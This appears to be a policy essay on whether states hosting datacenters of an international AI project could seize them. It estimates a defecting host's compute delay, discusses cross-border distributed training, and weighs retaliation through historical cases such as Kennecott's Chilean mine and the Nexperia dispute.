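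Bankers Trust was preparing to appeal when the US Treasury licensed it to pay on 9 October, according to MEES's *US Allows Bankers Trust to Repay Libya* (1987). In a letter to Congress published by the Reagan Library (1988), Reagan put the sum at about $292 million plus interest and said the license covered only the funds in this lawsuit, so the United States released the money without conceding the principle. A second English judge largely followed Staughton's reasoning in a similar case against another American bank, Manufacturers Hanover Trust, according to Ellinger's *Banks and Extra-Territorial Orders*.

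The Libyan bank won because the host country had not joined the freeze and had a court willing to rule against its own government's wishes. If Britain had also frozen the money, as many governments jointly froze Russia's reserves in 2022, the bank would have had little to sue over. It also helped that the United States was unwilling to leave one of its own banks in breach of an English judgment. The Libyan bank's demand was also simple to meet, because Bankers Trust could settle the debt with a single payment and Libya would not need Bankers Trust after that.

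A datacenter depends on continuing work by its operator. If the United States ordered an American company to stop serving a site in London, Staughton's reasoning would probably still require the company to do the work it does in London, such as cooling the machines and running the model already installed there. The reasoning would help much less with new versions of the model, because engineers in California write them and send them from there. Supplying those versions would require an illegal act in the United States, so an English court might well excuse the company. Even if it did not, English courts seldom order a company to keep providing a complicated service, and usually award damages instead, which would not replace a frontier model.

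The delay alone would be harmful. The Libyan bank waited 21 months for its money and received it with interest. If a datacenter went 21 months without new chips while the world's compute kept growing at its current rate, the datacenter's share of that compute would fall to about an eighth of what it had been.

### The International Criminal Court's email

A dispute over one email account has made European governments much more aware of this dependence. On 6 February 2025, President Trump ordered sanctions against Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which sits in The Hague and tries people for war crimes. In May, Quell (2025) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Quell attributed this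 to court staff and noted that Microsoft had not responded to a request for comment.

Microsoft disputes part of this account. It told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the official, and had never suspended its services to the ICC itself. Its president, Brad Smith, also denied that the company had cut off the court. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, later told a committee of British MPs that the decision to turn off the email was in substance the court's and "not Microsoft's". Microsoft then asked to correct the parliamentary record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

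Nobody disputes that Khan lost the account after the sanctions, only whether Microsoft or the court switched it off. The answer matters for Microsoft's reputation but much less for anyone who relies on an American supplier, since even the court would presumably have acted because of the American sanctions.

The Russian technology site CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the International Criminal Court decided to stop using systems from any company under American jurisdiction. But ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, turned down contracts with the court. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) attributes such decisions to fear of American sanctions. Like British Caledonian, ProcoliX was not governed by American law as a company, but American penalties could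 still hurt it.

On 9 October the United States sanctioned the entire International Criminal Court and gave it a six-month ultimatum, according to *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026). The same day, the Treasury issued a license with no end date that lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's software, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state agency's summary of a Dutch newspaper report. The court's software can therefore keep working, but only as long as Washington allows it. An American-run datacenter in a partner state could similarly run normally while depending on permission that the US government can withdraw.

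### A tax on building abroad

The home government can also stop companies from building datacenters abroad. On 20 November 2026 Trump told reporters that American companies that build datacenters in other countries would face "a tremendous tax", and that China would otherwise "take all of them". It was not clear whether he meant a tax or a ban, because he said both that companies would not be allowed to build abroad and that they could if they paid (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He also said that his administration would block a proposed datacenter in Finland.

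Trump said he had not yet told his own officials about the plan. He gave no rate or starting date and did not say whether existing sites would have to pay. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) adds that he named no legal authority for the tax. The US Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and the Democrats had just won control of Congress in the midterm elections. No bill or executive order appears to have followed by early December.

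The threat also fits badly with the administration's other policies. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had made it easier to export American technology to the United Arab Emirates. The November chip rule, which took effect the day before Trump spoke, added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted qualifying American companies that operate there. A tax would penalize American companies for building abroad, where that exemption gives them an advantage.

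Even so, allies should take the threat seriously. Leicht's plan depends on Washington seeing foreign sites as good for American business, and Trump's stated view is the opposite. "We want them to build it here," he said, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Jamaica Gleaner, *US tech companies that build AI data centres in other countries* (2026). By Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimates, a large German datacenter approved today would open in mid-2030, so its owner would have to guess at the next president's policy as well as Trump's.

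A host country could turn to non-American operators, which might avoid an American tax on American companies. But they would still need American chips, and the Commerce Department could require licenses for those chips as abruptly as it did for Brazil and Singapore.

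## What a host gains by keeping only its own share of the compute

If a host government seizes the datacenters on its territory and breaks with its partners, it keeps the chips in those datacenters but loses the use of everyone else's. How far this sets the host back depends on its share of the compute, s, and on how fast the stock of compute is growing.

### The length of the delay

Let C be all the compute the partners had together before the break. The host keeps sC. If it goes on adding chips so that its compute grows by a factor g each year, it has sC × g^t after t years. It is back at the old total when s × g^t = 1, which gives

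t = ln(1/s) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At g = 4 compute doubles every six months, so a host that keeps half the chips needs six months to get back to C. It never makes up the lost time, because the undivided stock would have kept growing too. It just stays six months behind. The table gives the delay in months for other values.

| Share kept (s) | g = 4 | g = 2.5 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
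| 0.75 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 26 | 39 | 52 |

The middle column is probably closest to the present. The formula uses the growth of the installed stock of computing power, which roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At g = 3, losing half of its compute sets a host back 7.6 months. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing somewhat more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). In 2023 it was growing about sixfold a year. If sales keep growing at the current rate, the stock's growth will settle at 2.5 times a year too. This slowdown helps the partners, because a host takes longer to recover when compute grows slowly.

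Nine months could be useful to them. MacAskill writes in the Forethought plan that being able to pause for even a few months during very rapid AI progress could be "hugely valuable". For comparison, in October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

However, MacAskill also describes a scenario in which American leaders take seriously the prospect of algorithms becoming 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At that pace, better algorithms would make up for losing half the compute in about 22 days. The real delay would be longer, because finding better algorithms also takes compute. Still, a government that expected gains that fast would have an unusually strong motive to seize the datacenters, and losing half the chips would do little to deter it.

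### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that the host has readable weights, keeps the staff it needs and still receives new chips. It also assumes that the host has no other chips to use, which would be wrong if the United States also seized commercial datacenters outside a joint project. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If an international project had 20 percent, half of it in the United States and half abroad, the United States would lose chips equal to 10 percent of the world's compute by breaking away. But other datacenters on its soil would hold about 62 percent, so it could replace what it had lost several times over, delayed only by the time it took to requisition those machines and move the work onto them.

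The supply of new chips matters even more. If the host also got the deliveries meant for its partners, it could grow from a half share back to C in about five months at g = 2.5. If new chips stopped arriving, for example because of an embargo, the host would never get back to C. It would have 20 percent of the compute the undivided project would have had after one year, and 8 percent after two.

A host in that position could still make some progress. Epoch AI notes that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. Existing chips can also become more useful. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore did about 1.8 times as much of this work. Some of that gain may come from newer chip designs, which the host would not have.

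### Training a model and running one

Losing chips hurts training much more than it hurts using a finished model. A training run takes a roughly fixed number of calculations, so on a share s of the chips it takes 1/s times as long. A 100-day run would take 133 days on three quarters of the chips, 200 days on half and 1,000 days on a tenth. If the host were cut off from the other chips on day 60, only the remaining 40 days of work would take longer.

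Stretching a run also stops making sense past a certain length, because a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI puts this economic limit at about nine months. A 100-day run reaches it at s = 0.37, and a host with a smaller share would do better to train a smaller model or wait for more chips.

Running a model takes far less compute than training it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical future model with 72 trillion parameters, or weights, of which 4 trillion are active at a time. Training it would occupy about 51,000 servers, with 3.7 million GPUs, for 100 days. One working copy would fit in the memory of roughly a dozen of those servers. Generating a token, a short piece of text, takes about 8 trillion calculations, or two per active parameter. One percent of the servers, working at a tenth of their peak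 speed, could therefore generate 2.5 million tokens a second, enough for 50,000 instances of the model to work at once at 50 tokens a second each.

A readable copy of the weights may be worth more to the host than a larger share of the chips, unless the partners have encrypted the weights in a way the host cannot undo. A government that wanted the model for cyberattacks or weapons research could do a great deal by running 50,000 copies of it.

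The host's share of the compute still matters for larger-scale work. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that publishing a model's weights does not by itself spread its capabilities widely, because running it at scale takes specialized compute that most people cannot afford. Developing the next model also takes a lot of compute. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A host with a copied model and few chips could use the model right away but would fall behind in improving it.

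### How one training run spans several sites

The usual way to train across distant sites is data parallelism, which puts a copy of the model at every site. Each site uses its own part of the training data to calculate how the weights should change. The sites then exchange and average these changes, called gradients, and all apply the same update, so their copies stay identical.

Companies already split training runs across datacenters within their own country. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several datacenters. GeekWire reports that Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart. In each case, one company controls the whole run.

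Epoch AI's plan for training its imaginary model joins 23 sites in the eastern United States with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each training step takes about five seconds, so the exchange after it has to take less than a quarter of a second to keep the slowdown under 5 percent. Distance is not a serious problem, since a signal crosses the whole network in only 24 milliseconds, but the links have to carry 6 petabits (6,000 trillion bits) per second. That is affordable on land, where it would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the datacenters.

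Training across an ocean would be much harder. MAREA, a transatlantic cable, carries 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of what the plan requires. Even if the project had the whole cable, each exchange would take almost six seconds. If the chips sat idle during each exchange, training would take more than twice as long.

A project that included Japan, Britain and the United States would therefore need its sites to communicate less. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, lets each site train alone for many steps. Each site then sends the total change in its weights since the last exchange, and a second optimization step combines these changes into one update. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version from Google. It divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step in the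 background, so the chips do not have to wait.

*Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's summary of the work (Douillard 2026), reports that this training method cut the bandwidth needed in a simulation with eight datacenters from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization over such links. In separate tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters, the method produced about the same quality as ordinary training.

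If the method worked equally well for Epoch AI's imaginary model, with each value compressed to four bits, a site would have to send about 2.4 terabits per second, or about 1 percent of MAREA's capacity. But this is a big extrapolation, because the imaginary model is 6,000 times larger than the one Google trained across regions. There is even less evidence from training runs that crossed borders. Startups have trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, and Kryś and colleagues report that these models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size.

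The number of sites may also be a limit. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that, for the same amount of compute, DiLoCo's results get worse with more workers or more steps between exchanges. Douillard and colleagues saw no loss of quality with eight separate groups of chips and a slight loss with sixteen, though they think larger models and more training data would help. If each of MacAskill's nine founding members ran its datacenters as one group, there would be nine groups, just above the eight that showed no loss.

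### When a country leaves during training

In a conventional training run, every site takes part in every step. If one country cuts its site's link, the other sites have to stop until engineers remove that site from the run and restart. The remaining sites still have complete copies of the model, so they lose time but little completed work.

Google's newer system would not need to stop. A central program called the syncer combines updates from only the sites that report in time. Douillard and colleagues set the minimum number of sites it needs at one in most experiments. They simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year. With the chips divided into eight groups, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that could shrink to work around failures. Training also continued after whole groups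 dropped out.

In those experiments, the broken hardware came back, whereas a country that defects takes its chips away for good. The rest of the run should still survive, but more slowly. The country that leaves can also continue training if it has enough data and its own syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. Its copy of the model would normally be at most 24 steps out of date, or about two minutes at five seconds a step, so the two runs would start from nearly the same model.

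A host could also do damage without leaving. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated unreliable links with a tiny model. The effect was too small to tell from chance when sites missed 2 percent of the exchanges, but the model's final error was 16 percent higher when they missed 21 to 25 percent in long outages. Corrupted updates were worse: in a test with a small language model, random errors in one in a million of the bits that set the scale of the updates ended the run. A normal transmission check would catch accidental errors like these, but not a site that deliberately sent false updates.

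A project could divide the model among its hosts so that none of them gets a full copy. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes splitting the model into successive stages and giving each participant only some of them. Other participants hold duplicates, so no stage is lost when one participant drops out. In the stricter version, each participant holds only one stage.

Splitting a model into stages held by different countries, with a duplicate of each stage elsewhere, is hard when one host has a dominant share of the compute. Suppose the United States has half the compute and may hold only one stage. That stage has to make up at least half the work to keep all the American chips busy. If it makes up exactly half, the other countries need all their chips for the remaining stages and have none left to duplicate the American one. If the United States then leaves, neither side has a working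 model. That might deter it from leaving, but it would also let it destroy the project. Keeping a full copy of the model at every site protects the partners against this, but it also gives every host the whole model.

### A majority host and a host with 5 percent

Keeping only its own 72 percent of the world's AI compute would set the United States back about four months at g = 2.5. Its partners would be much worse off. Even if all countries other than the United States and China pooled their 18 percent, they would be 18 months behind the United States.

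If the United States had exactly half of the compute, neither it nor the other countries combined would be ahead. This is a better argument for MacAskill's 50 percent than the nine-month delay, but it depends on the other countries continuing to work together. If the eight other founders divided the remaining half equally and then worked separately, each would have about 6 percent of the compute and be 27 months behind the United States.

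A host with 5 percent of the compute, more than the whole European Union has, would gain very little for training by breaking away. It would fall more than three years behind, and a training run that takes 100 days on the combined compute would take it five and a half years. Its departure would set the others back only about 20 days.

A host with a readable copy of a finished model's weights could run many copies of the model on a small share of the compute. With 5 percent of the servers in Epoch AI's example, it could run about 250,000 copies at once. If the partners cut its share to 1 percent, it could still run 50,000.

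## Whether retaliation by partner states deters a host

A host that seizes the datacenters on its soil loses access to the compute in other countries, and its partners could punish it further. They could stop selling it chips, shut down its companies' datacenters in their own countries, or close their markets to its AI services. If every country in an arrangement holds something the others need, a host might lose more than it gains from a seizure, and it would then not attempt one.

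### The hostage argument

A government that weighs this calmly will seize the datacenters if

G > p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + … + pₙCₙ

where G is what it gains, pᵢ is the probability that partner i retaliates and Cᵢ is what that retaliation would cost the host. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the seizure would bring the host a gain of 100.

| Partner | Retaliation | Probability | Cost to the host | Expected cost |
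|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stops chip deliveries | 0.5 | 120 | 60 |
| B | Shuts the host's datacenters on its soil | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| C | Closes its market | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |

The expected costs add up to 90, so the host seizes. If A can convince the host that the chance of an embargo is 60 percent, the total rises to 102 and the host does not seize. But if another supplier would replace half of A's chips, the embargo would cost the host only 60, the total would fall to 66, and the host would seize despite the higher chance of an embargo.

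People can secure a promise by handing over something they value. The economist Oliver Williamson formalized this ancient idea in a 1983 article, which he reworked as a chapter of *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson 1985). In his model, a supplier spends k on equipment that is useful only for one buyer's order, then v to make the goods. The buyer may cancel in between. If canceling is free, the supplier charges more to cover the risk, and the buyer cancels some orders that were worth filling. If the buyer instead hands over a hostage worth k to both sides, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels, the price becomes v + k. The buyer gives up k whether or not it cancels, so taking delivery costs it only v more than canceling. It therefore cancels only when the goods are worth less to it than v, the cost of making them.

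Williamson also saw that whoever holds a hostage may want to keep it. A supplier could provoke a breach, or find one on a technicality, in order to collect. A king who loves two daughters equally and has to give one as a hostage is therefore "better advised to offer the ugly one". The best hostage for this purpose is precious to the giver and worthless to the holder. (It is a poor hostage in another way, because it won't compensate the holder if the giver breaks the promise.)

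When partners put a datacenter full of working chips in a host state, they give the host control of an asset it would very much like to own. A readable copy of a frontier model makes the problem worse, because the host can copy the weights and keep them even if it returns the datacenter.

The inequality also treats the partners as deciding separately, and each has a reason to leave the punishing to others. If the rest stop selling to the host, a country that continues can charge high prices. Medieval merchants had the same problem when rulers robbed them. According to reading notes on adambrown.info, the economic historians Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argue that guilds solved it by making rulers' promises credible, and that rulers therefore encouraged merchants to form them. A government that wants foreign datacenters on its soil might similarly benefit if its partners commit in advance to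 act together. The voting rules in MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project do not commit the partners to joint action after a seizure.

### Sunk capital and the flow of new chips

Before a company builds abroad, it can choose among countries, and governments have to compete for it. Once it has built, it can't easily move its investment. The economist Raymond Vernon described this shift in bargaining power in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and scholars call it the obsolescing bargain. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, explain that the company's assets become hostages while local people learn the business and need the foreign company less. The host then raises taxes, adds conditions and may finally take everything. Vernon's idea fit well with the wave of nationalizations of mines and oil fields in the early 1970s.

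Phillips-Robins and colleagues count the same effect as an advantage of hosting AI. They write that governments find it easier to regulate and negotiate with a company that has "sunk capital into" their jurisdiction.

In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries and found that the companies generally did not lose bargaining power over time as they had in mining. Eden and colleagues note that this was especially true of high-technology firms. If a company keeps bringing new technology, products or access to export markets, the host still needs it. Eden and colleagues also cite a study of carmakers in Mexico, where the government's bargaining position was strongest before the companies arrived, because they wanted to enter the Mexican market. The companies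 gained bargaining power once they had ties to local suppliers and customers.

AI datacenters seem to be more like carmakers than copper mines. Whoever owns a mine can extract its ore, but a datacenter that gets no new chips or model updates soon falls behind. Most of a datacenter's value in five years will come from chips and models it has not yet received.

In *Nuevo trato a las materias primas*, an essay on raw materials from the early 1970s, the political scientist Theodore Moran argued that power lies with whoever controls the stage of an industry that is hardest for newcomers to enter. In bananas, that stage was shipping and distribution, so United Fruit could sell plantations to Central American growers, keep its ships, and leave the growers to bear the risk of market swings. Bolivia nationalized its tin mines after its 1952 revolution but still had to send the ore to smelters in England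 and Texas that the former owners controlled.

A country that hosts datacenters but does not make chips is in roughly Bolivia's position. Its need for chips and updates reverses Vernon's effect, but this protects the American companies that supply them much more than it protects other partner states. Norway, for example, does not supply chips, so it could not punish a Canadian seizure by withholding them.

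Dependence on a supplier doesn't always restrain a government either. Russia kept hundreds of leased Western aircraft in 2022 although it relied on their makers for spare parts. The reversal also holds only for a host that wants to stay at the frontier, because a host that wants a particular model and can read its weights gets most of what it wants on the first day of the seizure.

### Kennecott's creditors on three continents

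In the 1960s an American mining company tried to make itself too costly to expropriate. Kennecott owned El Teniente, a huge copper mine in Chile. According to Simpson (2011), in *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses*, the head of its Chilean operations had thought since the mid-1950s that nationalization was inevitable. The mine needed a large investment just to maintain its output. When President Eduardo Frei called in 1964 for Chilean part-ownership of the copper industry, Kennecott surprised his negotiators by offering to sell the state 51 percent of the mine.

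Kennecott then financed the expansion entirely with money from others. It lent the joint venture the $80 million that Chile had paid for the shares. The Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, put in $110 million, and Chile's state copper corporation put in $24 million. Kennecott raised another $45 million by signing long-term sales contracts with European and Asian customers and selling the right to collect on them. A group of European banks bought $30 million of these rights and a Japanese one bought $15 million. A US government agency insured the $80 million loan against expropriation, and the Chilean state guaranteed that loan and the Export-Import Bank's under New York law. Simpson quotes Robert Haldeman, a Kennecott executive, saying the aim was to ensure that nobody could expropriate the company without "upsetting relations to customers, creditors, and governments on three continents".

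Chile nationalized the mine anyway, in July 1971, under President Salvador Allende. In October it announced that it would pay nothing for most of the copper mines, after deducting what it considered excess profits from the compensation.

Kennecott got its $80 million loan back with interest. Moran (1973), in *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations*, put its compensation at $93 million or more. Kennecott had also taken about $115 million in profits since 1964 from a business whose net worth was $69 million at the start. Anaconda, the other big American copper company in Chile, had built no such network and got nothing at the time. Kennecott also claimed about $178 million for its remaining shares and had not been able to collect it, so on those figures it had recovered about a third of what it thought Chile owed. Eden and colleagues therefore overstate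 its compensation when they describe it as nearly full.

So the network limited Kennecott's loss but did not prevent the seizure. Moran gives one reason in a footnote. While Kennecott was arranging its contracts, people in Santiago generally expected the next president to be another Christian Democrat or a conservative, whom some foreign pressure might influence. Nobody had planned for a mass movement for nationalization that reached even the conservative candidate's campaign. Kennecott had given a government that weighed the consequences good reason not to seize the mines, but it then faced a government whose supporters wanted them regardless.

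The customers and creditors also had little reason to take Kennecott's side. Chilean mines produced about 712,000 tons of copper in 1971, a third less than the companies had planned but 13 percent more than in their previous best year, and buyers could still get Chilean copper at the world price. Chile owed about $3 billion abroad, and its creditors had reason to keep it solvent so that it could repay them. When Chile asked for a moratorium, they agreed to new credit terms in April 1972, and the United States was among them.

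The American government, at least, did put pressure on Chile. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that State and Treasury officials coordinated this pressure with the company. Two days after Chile's October announcement, Secretary of State William Rogers publicly warned it about its international obligations, according to *Chile*, a collection of articles about the Allende years. The World Bank raised the dispute when considering loans to Chile, and Washington kept voting against them. The seizure itself was also expensive. The CIA reported that the mines had already lost many technicians and estimated that a lasting 20 percent shortfall in output would cost Chile some $600 million in earnings by 1976.

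The military regime that overthrew Allende in 1973 agreed to pay the companies far more than the 1971 terms, according to *Compensating the Multinationals* (1975). Time's *NATIONALIZATION* reported that the new government badly needed foreign loans, and that Chilean officials admitted needing foreign expertise to get the mines running well again. It is hard to say how much Kennecott's contracts contributed to this, since the Nixon administration was hostile to Allende for many other reasons. The pressure also took years and worked only under a different government.

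Retaliation is also hard to keep up when one country sees a chance to profit. Iraq nationalized its main oil consortium in June 1972, and the consortium threatened buyers with lawsuits. By the end of that month, according to newspaper reports that Moran cites, France had secured Iraqi oil for ten years on the old terms, while Japan said it would buy none until Iraq and the consortium settled.

### China's answer over Nexperia

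The Dutch government's intervention at the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025 drew a much faster response. Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use by the billion. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act to take the power to block or reverse the company's decisions, out of concern that its management was moving technology and production to China. In early October, at the request of other Nexperia executives, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a custodian's control.

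China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories and their subcontractors. About 70 percent of Nexperia's chips went through China for packaging, which turns a piece of silicon into a usable part. Within weeks carmakers warned of shutdowns, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. Nexperia's Dutch head office worsened the disruption in late October when it stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese packaging plant.

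On 1 November, two days after Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping, China said it would allow some exports again. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, fifty days after issuing it.

The prospect of Chinese retaliation did not prevent the intervention, even though it was public knowledge where Nexperia packaged its chips. The retaliation did help get the minister's order suspended, but the court's separate measures stayed in place. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company and kept Zhang out of his job, so the owner still hadn't regained control. China therefore got back less than it seemed to in November. It also eased its own ban as part of a wider trade truce with the United States, so it is hard to say who gave way to whom.

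The export ban was effective because carmakers keep small stocks of parts and can't finish a car without them. A similar ban on AI chips would hurt datacenters much less, because the installed chips keep working after deliveries stop. The host would mainly lose future growth in computing capacity.

The ban also hurt companies in Germany, Japan and Mexico that had nothing to do with the dispute. Some of them could press the Dutch government to back down, which helped China. If a country retaliated against a host within an alliance, the bystanders hurt would be in other allied countries, and they might press the retaliating country to stop.

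### Masks and vaccines among allies

Allies withheld essential goods from one another in 2020 and 2021. On 4 March 2020, Germany banned exports of masks and other protective equipment, even to other EU members, while Italy was asking for help. German customs held up a truck carrying 240,000 masks to Switzerland, and the Swiss government summoned the German ambassador. Germany lifted the ban on 19 March, after the EU set up a common system of permits for exports outside the bloc, which lasted until late May.

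On 3 April, the American mask manufacturer 3M said the White House had asked it to stop sending respirators to Canada and Latin America. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, pointed out that Canadian nurses crossed the border every day to work in Detroit's hospitals, and a mill in British Columbia supplied pulp for American medical masks. He said he did not want to retaliate. On 6 April, 3M announced a deal under which it would import 166.5 million respirators, mostly from its factory in China, and keep supplying Canada and Latin America. American export controls on other shipments lasted, with changes, until mid-2021.

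The EU required permits for vaccine exports from the end of January 2021 until the end of the year. In March, Italy used this requirement to stop about 250,000 doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine from going to Australia. This is the only shipment that an EU country is publicly known to have refused under the system. Australia complained but had little means of retaliating. The EU also threatened to withhold doses from Britain, but Pfizer's European factories used lipids made by a company in Yorkshire. The EU tightened its rules but never stopped a Pfizer shipment to Britain.

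These cases support the hostage argument fairly well. Canada and Britain, which supplied something the other side needed quickly, kept their deliveries, while Australia lost one. Three cases can't prove much, especially since 3M had its own commercial reasons to resist and the doses Australia lost were a small part of its order. The bans also show that an alliance offers little protection in the first weeks of an emergency. Germany imposed its ban without waiting to see whether its neighbors would object, and the ban ended when a common arrangement replaced it.

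### Taking compute offline

Leicht's version of the hostage argument depends on hosts being able to turn off the machines. If the world lost 10 percent of its inference compute, the price increase would depend on how readily users cut back. If they use 1 percent less for each 1 percent rise in price, the price would go up by about 11 percent. If they use only 0.2 percent less, it would go up by about 69 percent, which would hurt a great many businesses.

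Ten percent of the world's AI compute is an ambitious share for the group. All countries other than the United States and China together have about 18 percent, so the group would need more than half of that, probably including machines in the Gulf. The shock would also fade, because at the recent rate of growth the world would replace that 10 percent in about a month. But demand is growing too, and prices would stay higher than they would otherwise have been.

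Leicht, like Phillips-Robins and colleagues, compares such a group to OPEC. The comparison understates the cost of withholding compute. Oil left in the ground can still be sold next year, perhaps for more, while an idle chip loses value as it ages. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site running at full capacity takes in nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus would forgo almost $2 billion for every month it was shut down. OPEC also produces around a third of the world's crude oil, and its members spent decades learning to cut output together.

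Much of that lost revenue would belong to an American company. This suits Leicht, who wants hosts to have leverage over developers that might break their contracts, but it gives hosts less leverage over the American government. If the government had just taken over a company's datacenters in Texas, it might not care much that the company was losing money in France. It could also give American users priority at the datacenters it controls, leaving other countries to pay the higher prices, including those that turned off their datacenters.

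Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives a medieval example of this kind of mistake. King Stephen of England held John Marshal's young son and threatened to kill him unless John surrendered a castle. John replied that he still had the boy's brother, and the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen had overestimated how much the hostage was worth to John, and he could not bring himself to kill the boy. A country whose compute triples in a year could likewise replace datacenters seized by another state, so the threat of losing them may not deter it.

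### Withholding chips

A chip embargo would be more serious. An American threat to impose one on a small host appears to satisfy the inequality for deterrence, because no supplier outside the American export system sells comparable chips. The host would be giving up its future in AI for a few percent of the world's chips. Only a host that was reckless, desperate, or very eager to obtain a particular model would try it.

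The partners' threats against the United States are weaker. MacAskill's Forethought plan lists some threats that other countries could use to get the United States to join the project, and they could presumably make the same threats after a seizure. They could refuse to supply AI chips or extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. They could also supply China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects or close their markets to American AI products.

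Refusing to sell lithography machines would take a long time to have any effect. A new machine takes months to install, making chips with it takes months more, and most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan that already have their machines. South Korea could act faster, since its companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Taiwan could act fastest, by stopping chip shipments. But Taiwan is not a founder in MacAskill's plan, so it would have no special standing in the project despite having the strongest threat. It would also be very reluctant to use that threat, because it relies on the United States to defend it against China.

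The United States could retaliate against each of these countries. For instance, ASML's light sources come from a subsidiary in San Diego, so an embargo on the United States might soon stop ASML from building machines for anyone.

If the suppliers did all maintain the embargo, the host would fall further behind every month it lasted. That may still be too slow to deter a host that expects to need only a few months.

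### Foreign shareholders

Retaliation might be more reliable if it came from people inside the host state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes something like this in a 2025 working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Under his proposal, private companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments all over the world would be encouraged to buy their shares, up to a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country. The companies would also put some datacenters and copies of model weights abroad. Bostrom argues that the US government might be less likely to try to confiscate the companies' assets if it knew it would miss important ones overseas, and that other governments could, as a last resort, seize the datacenters on their own soil.

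The shareholding is meant to give rich and influential Americans a financial interest in protecting the company. They would own stock too, and would lose money if their government violated its property rights. Multinational companies do something similar when they build in countries with weak courts and invite prominent local families to invest. The American shareholders could lobby senators immediately, without having to coordinate an embargo or wait for a shipment to run out.

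Bostrom prefers this to an intergovernmental project partly because property law is old and familiar, while a new treaty organization would have no track record. He also acknowledges that an AI company's huge profits would make it a tempting target. Defense contractors protect themselves by spreading factories across important political districts, but an AI company would employ few people for its size and might be blamed for mass unemployment.

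Domestic investors may also be easy to buy off. A government can seize a company and compensate its own citizens, or leave the shares alone and tell the managers whom to serve. The share price might even rise. Foreign shareholders would still receive dividends while their countries lost access to the model, but a partner state worried about access would find dividends a poor substitute. In Kennecott's case, the Chilean state already owned 51 percent of El Teniente and would have shared in any damage to it, but still took the rest. Bostrom could fairly answer that he is counting on private owners, who care more about losing money than a state does.

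### A host that expects to win within months

All these punishments come after the seizure, and most take effect slowly. A government that expected AGI to give it a decisive lead within months might ignore what its partners could do to it in a year. It might expect that by then it could make its own chips, do without its partners' markets or dictate terms to them.

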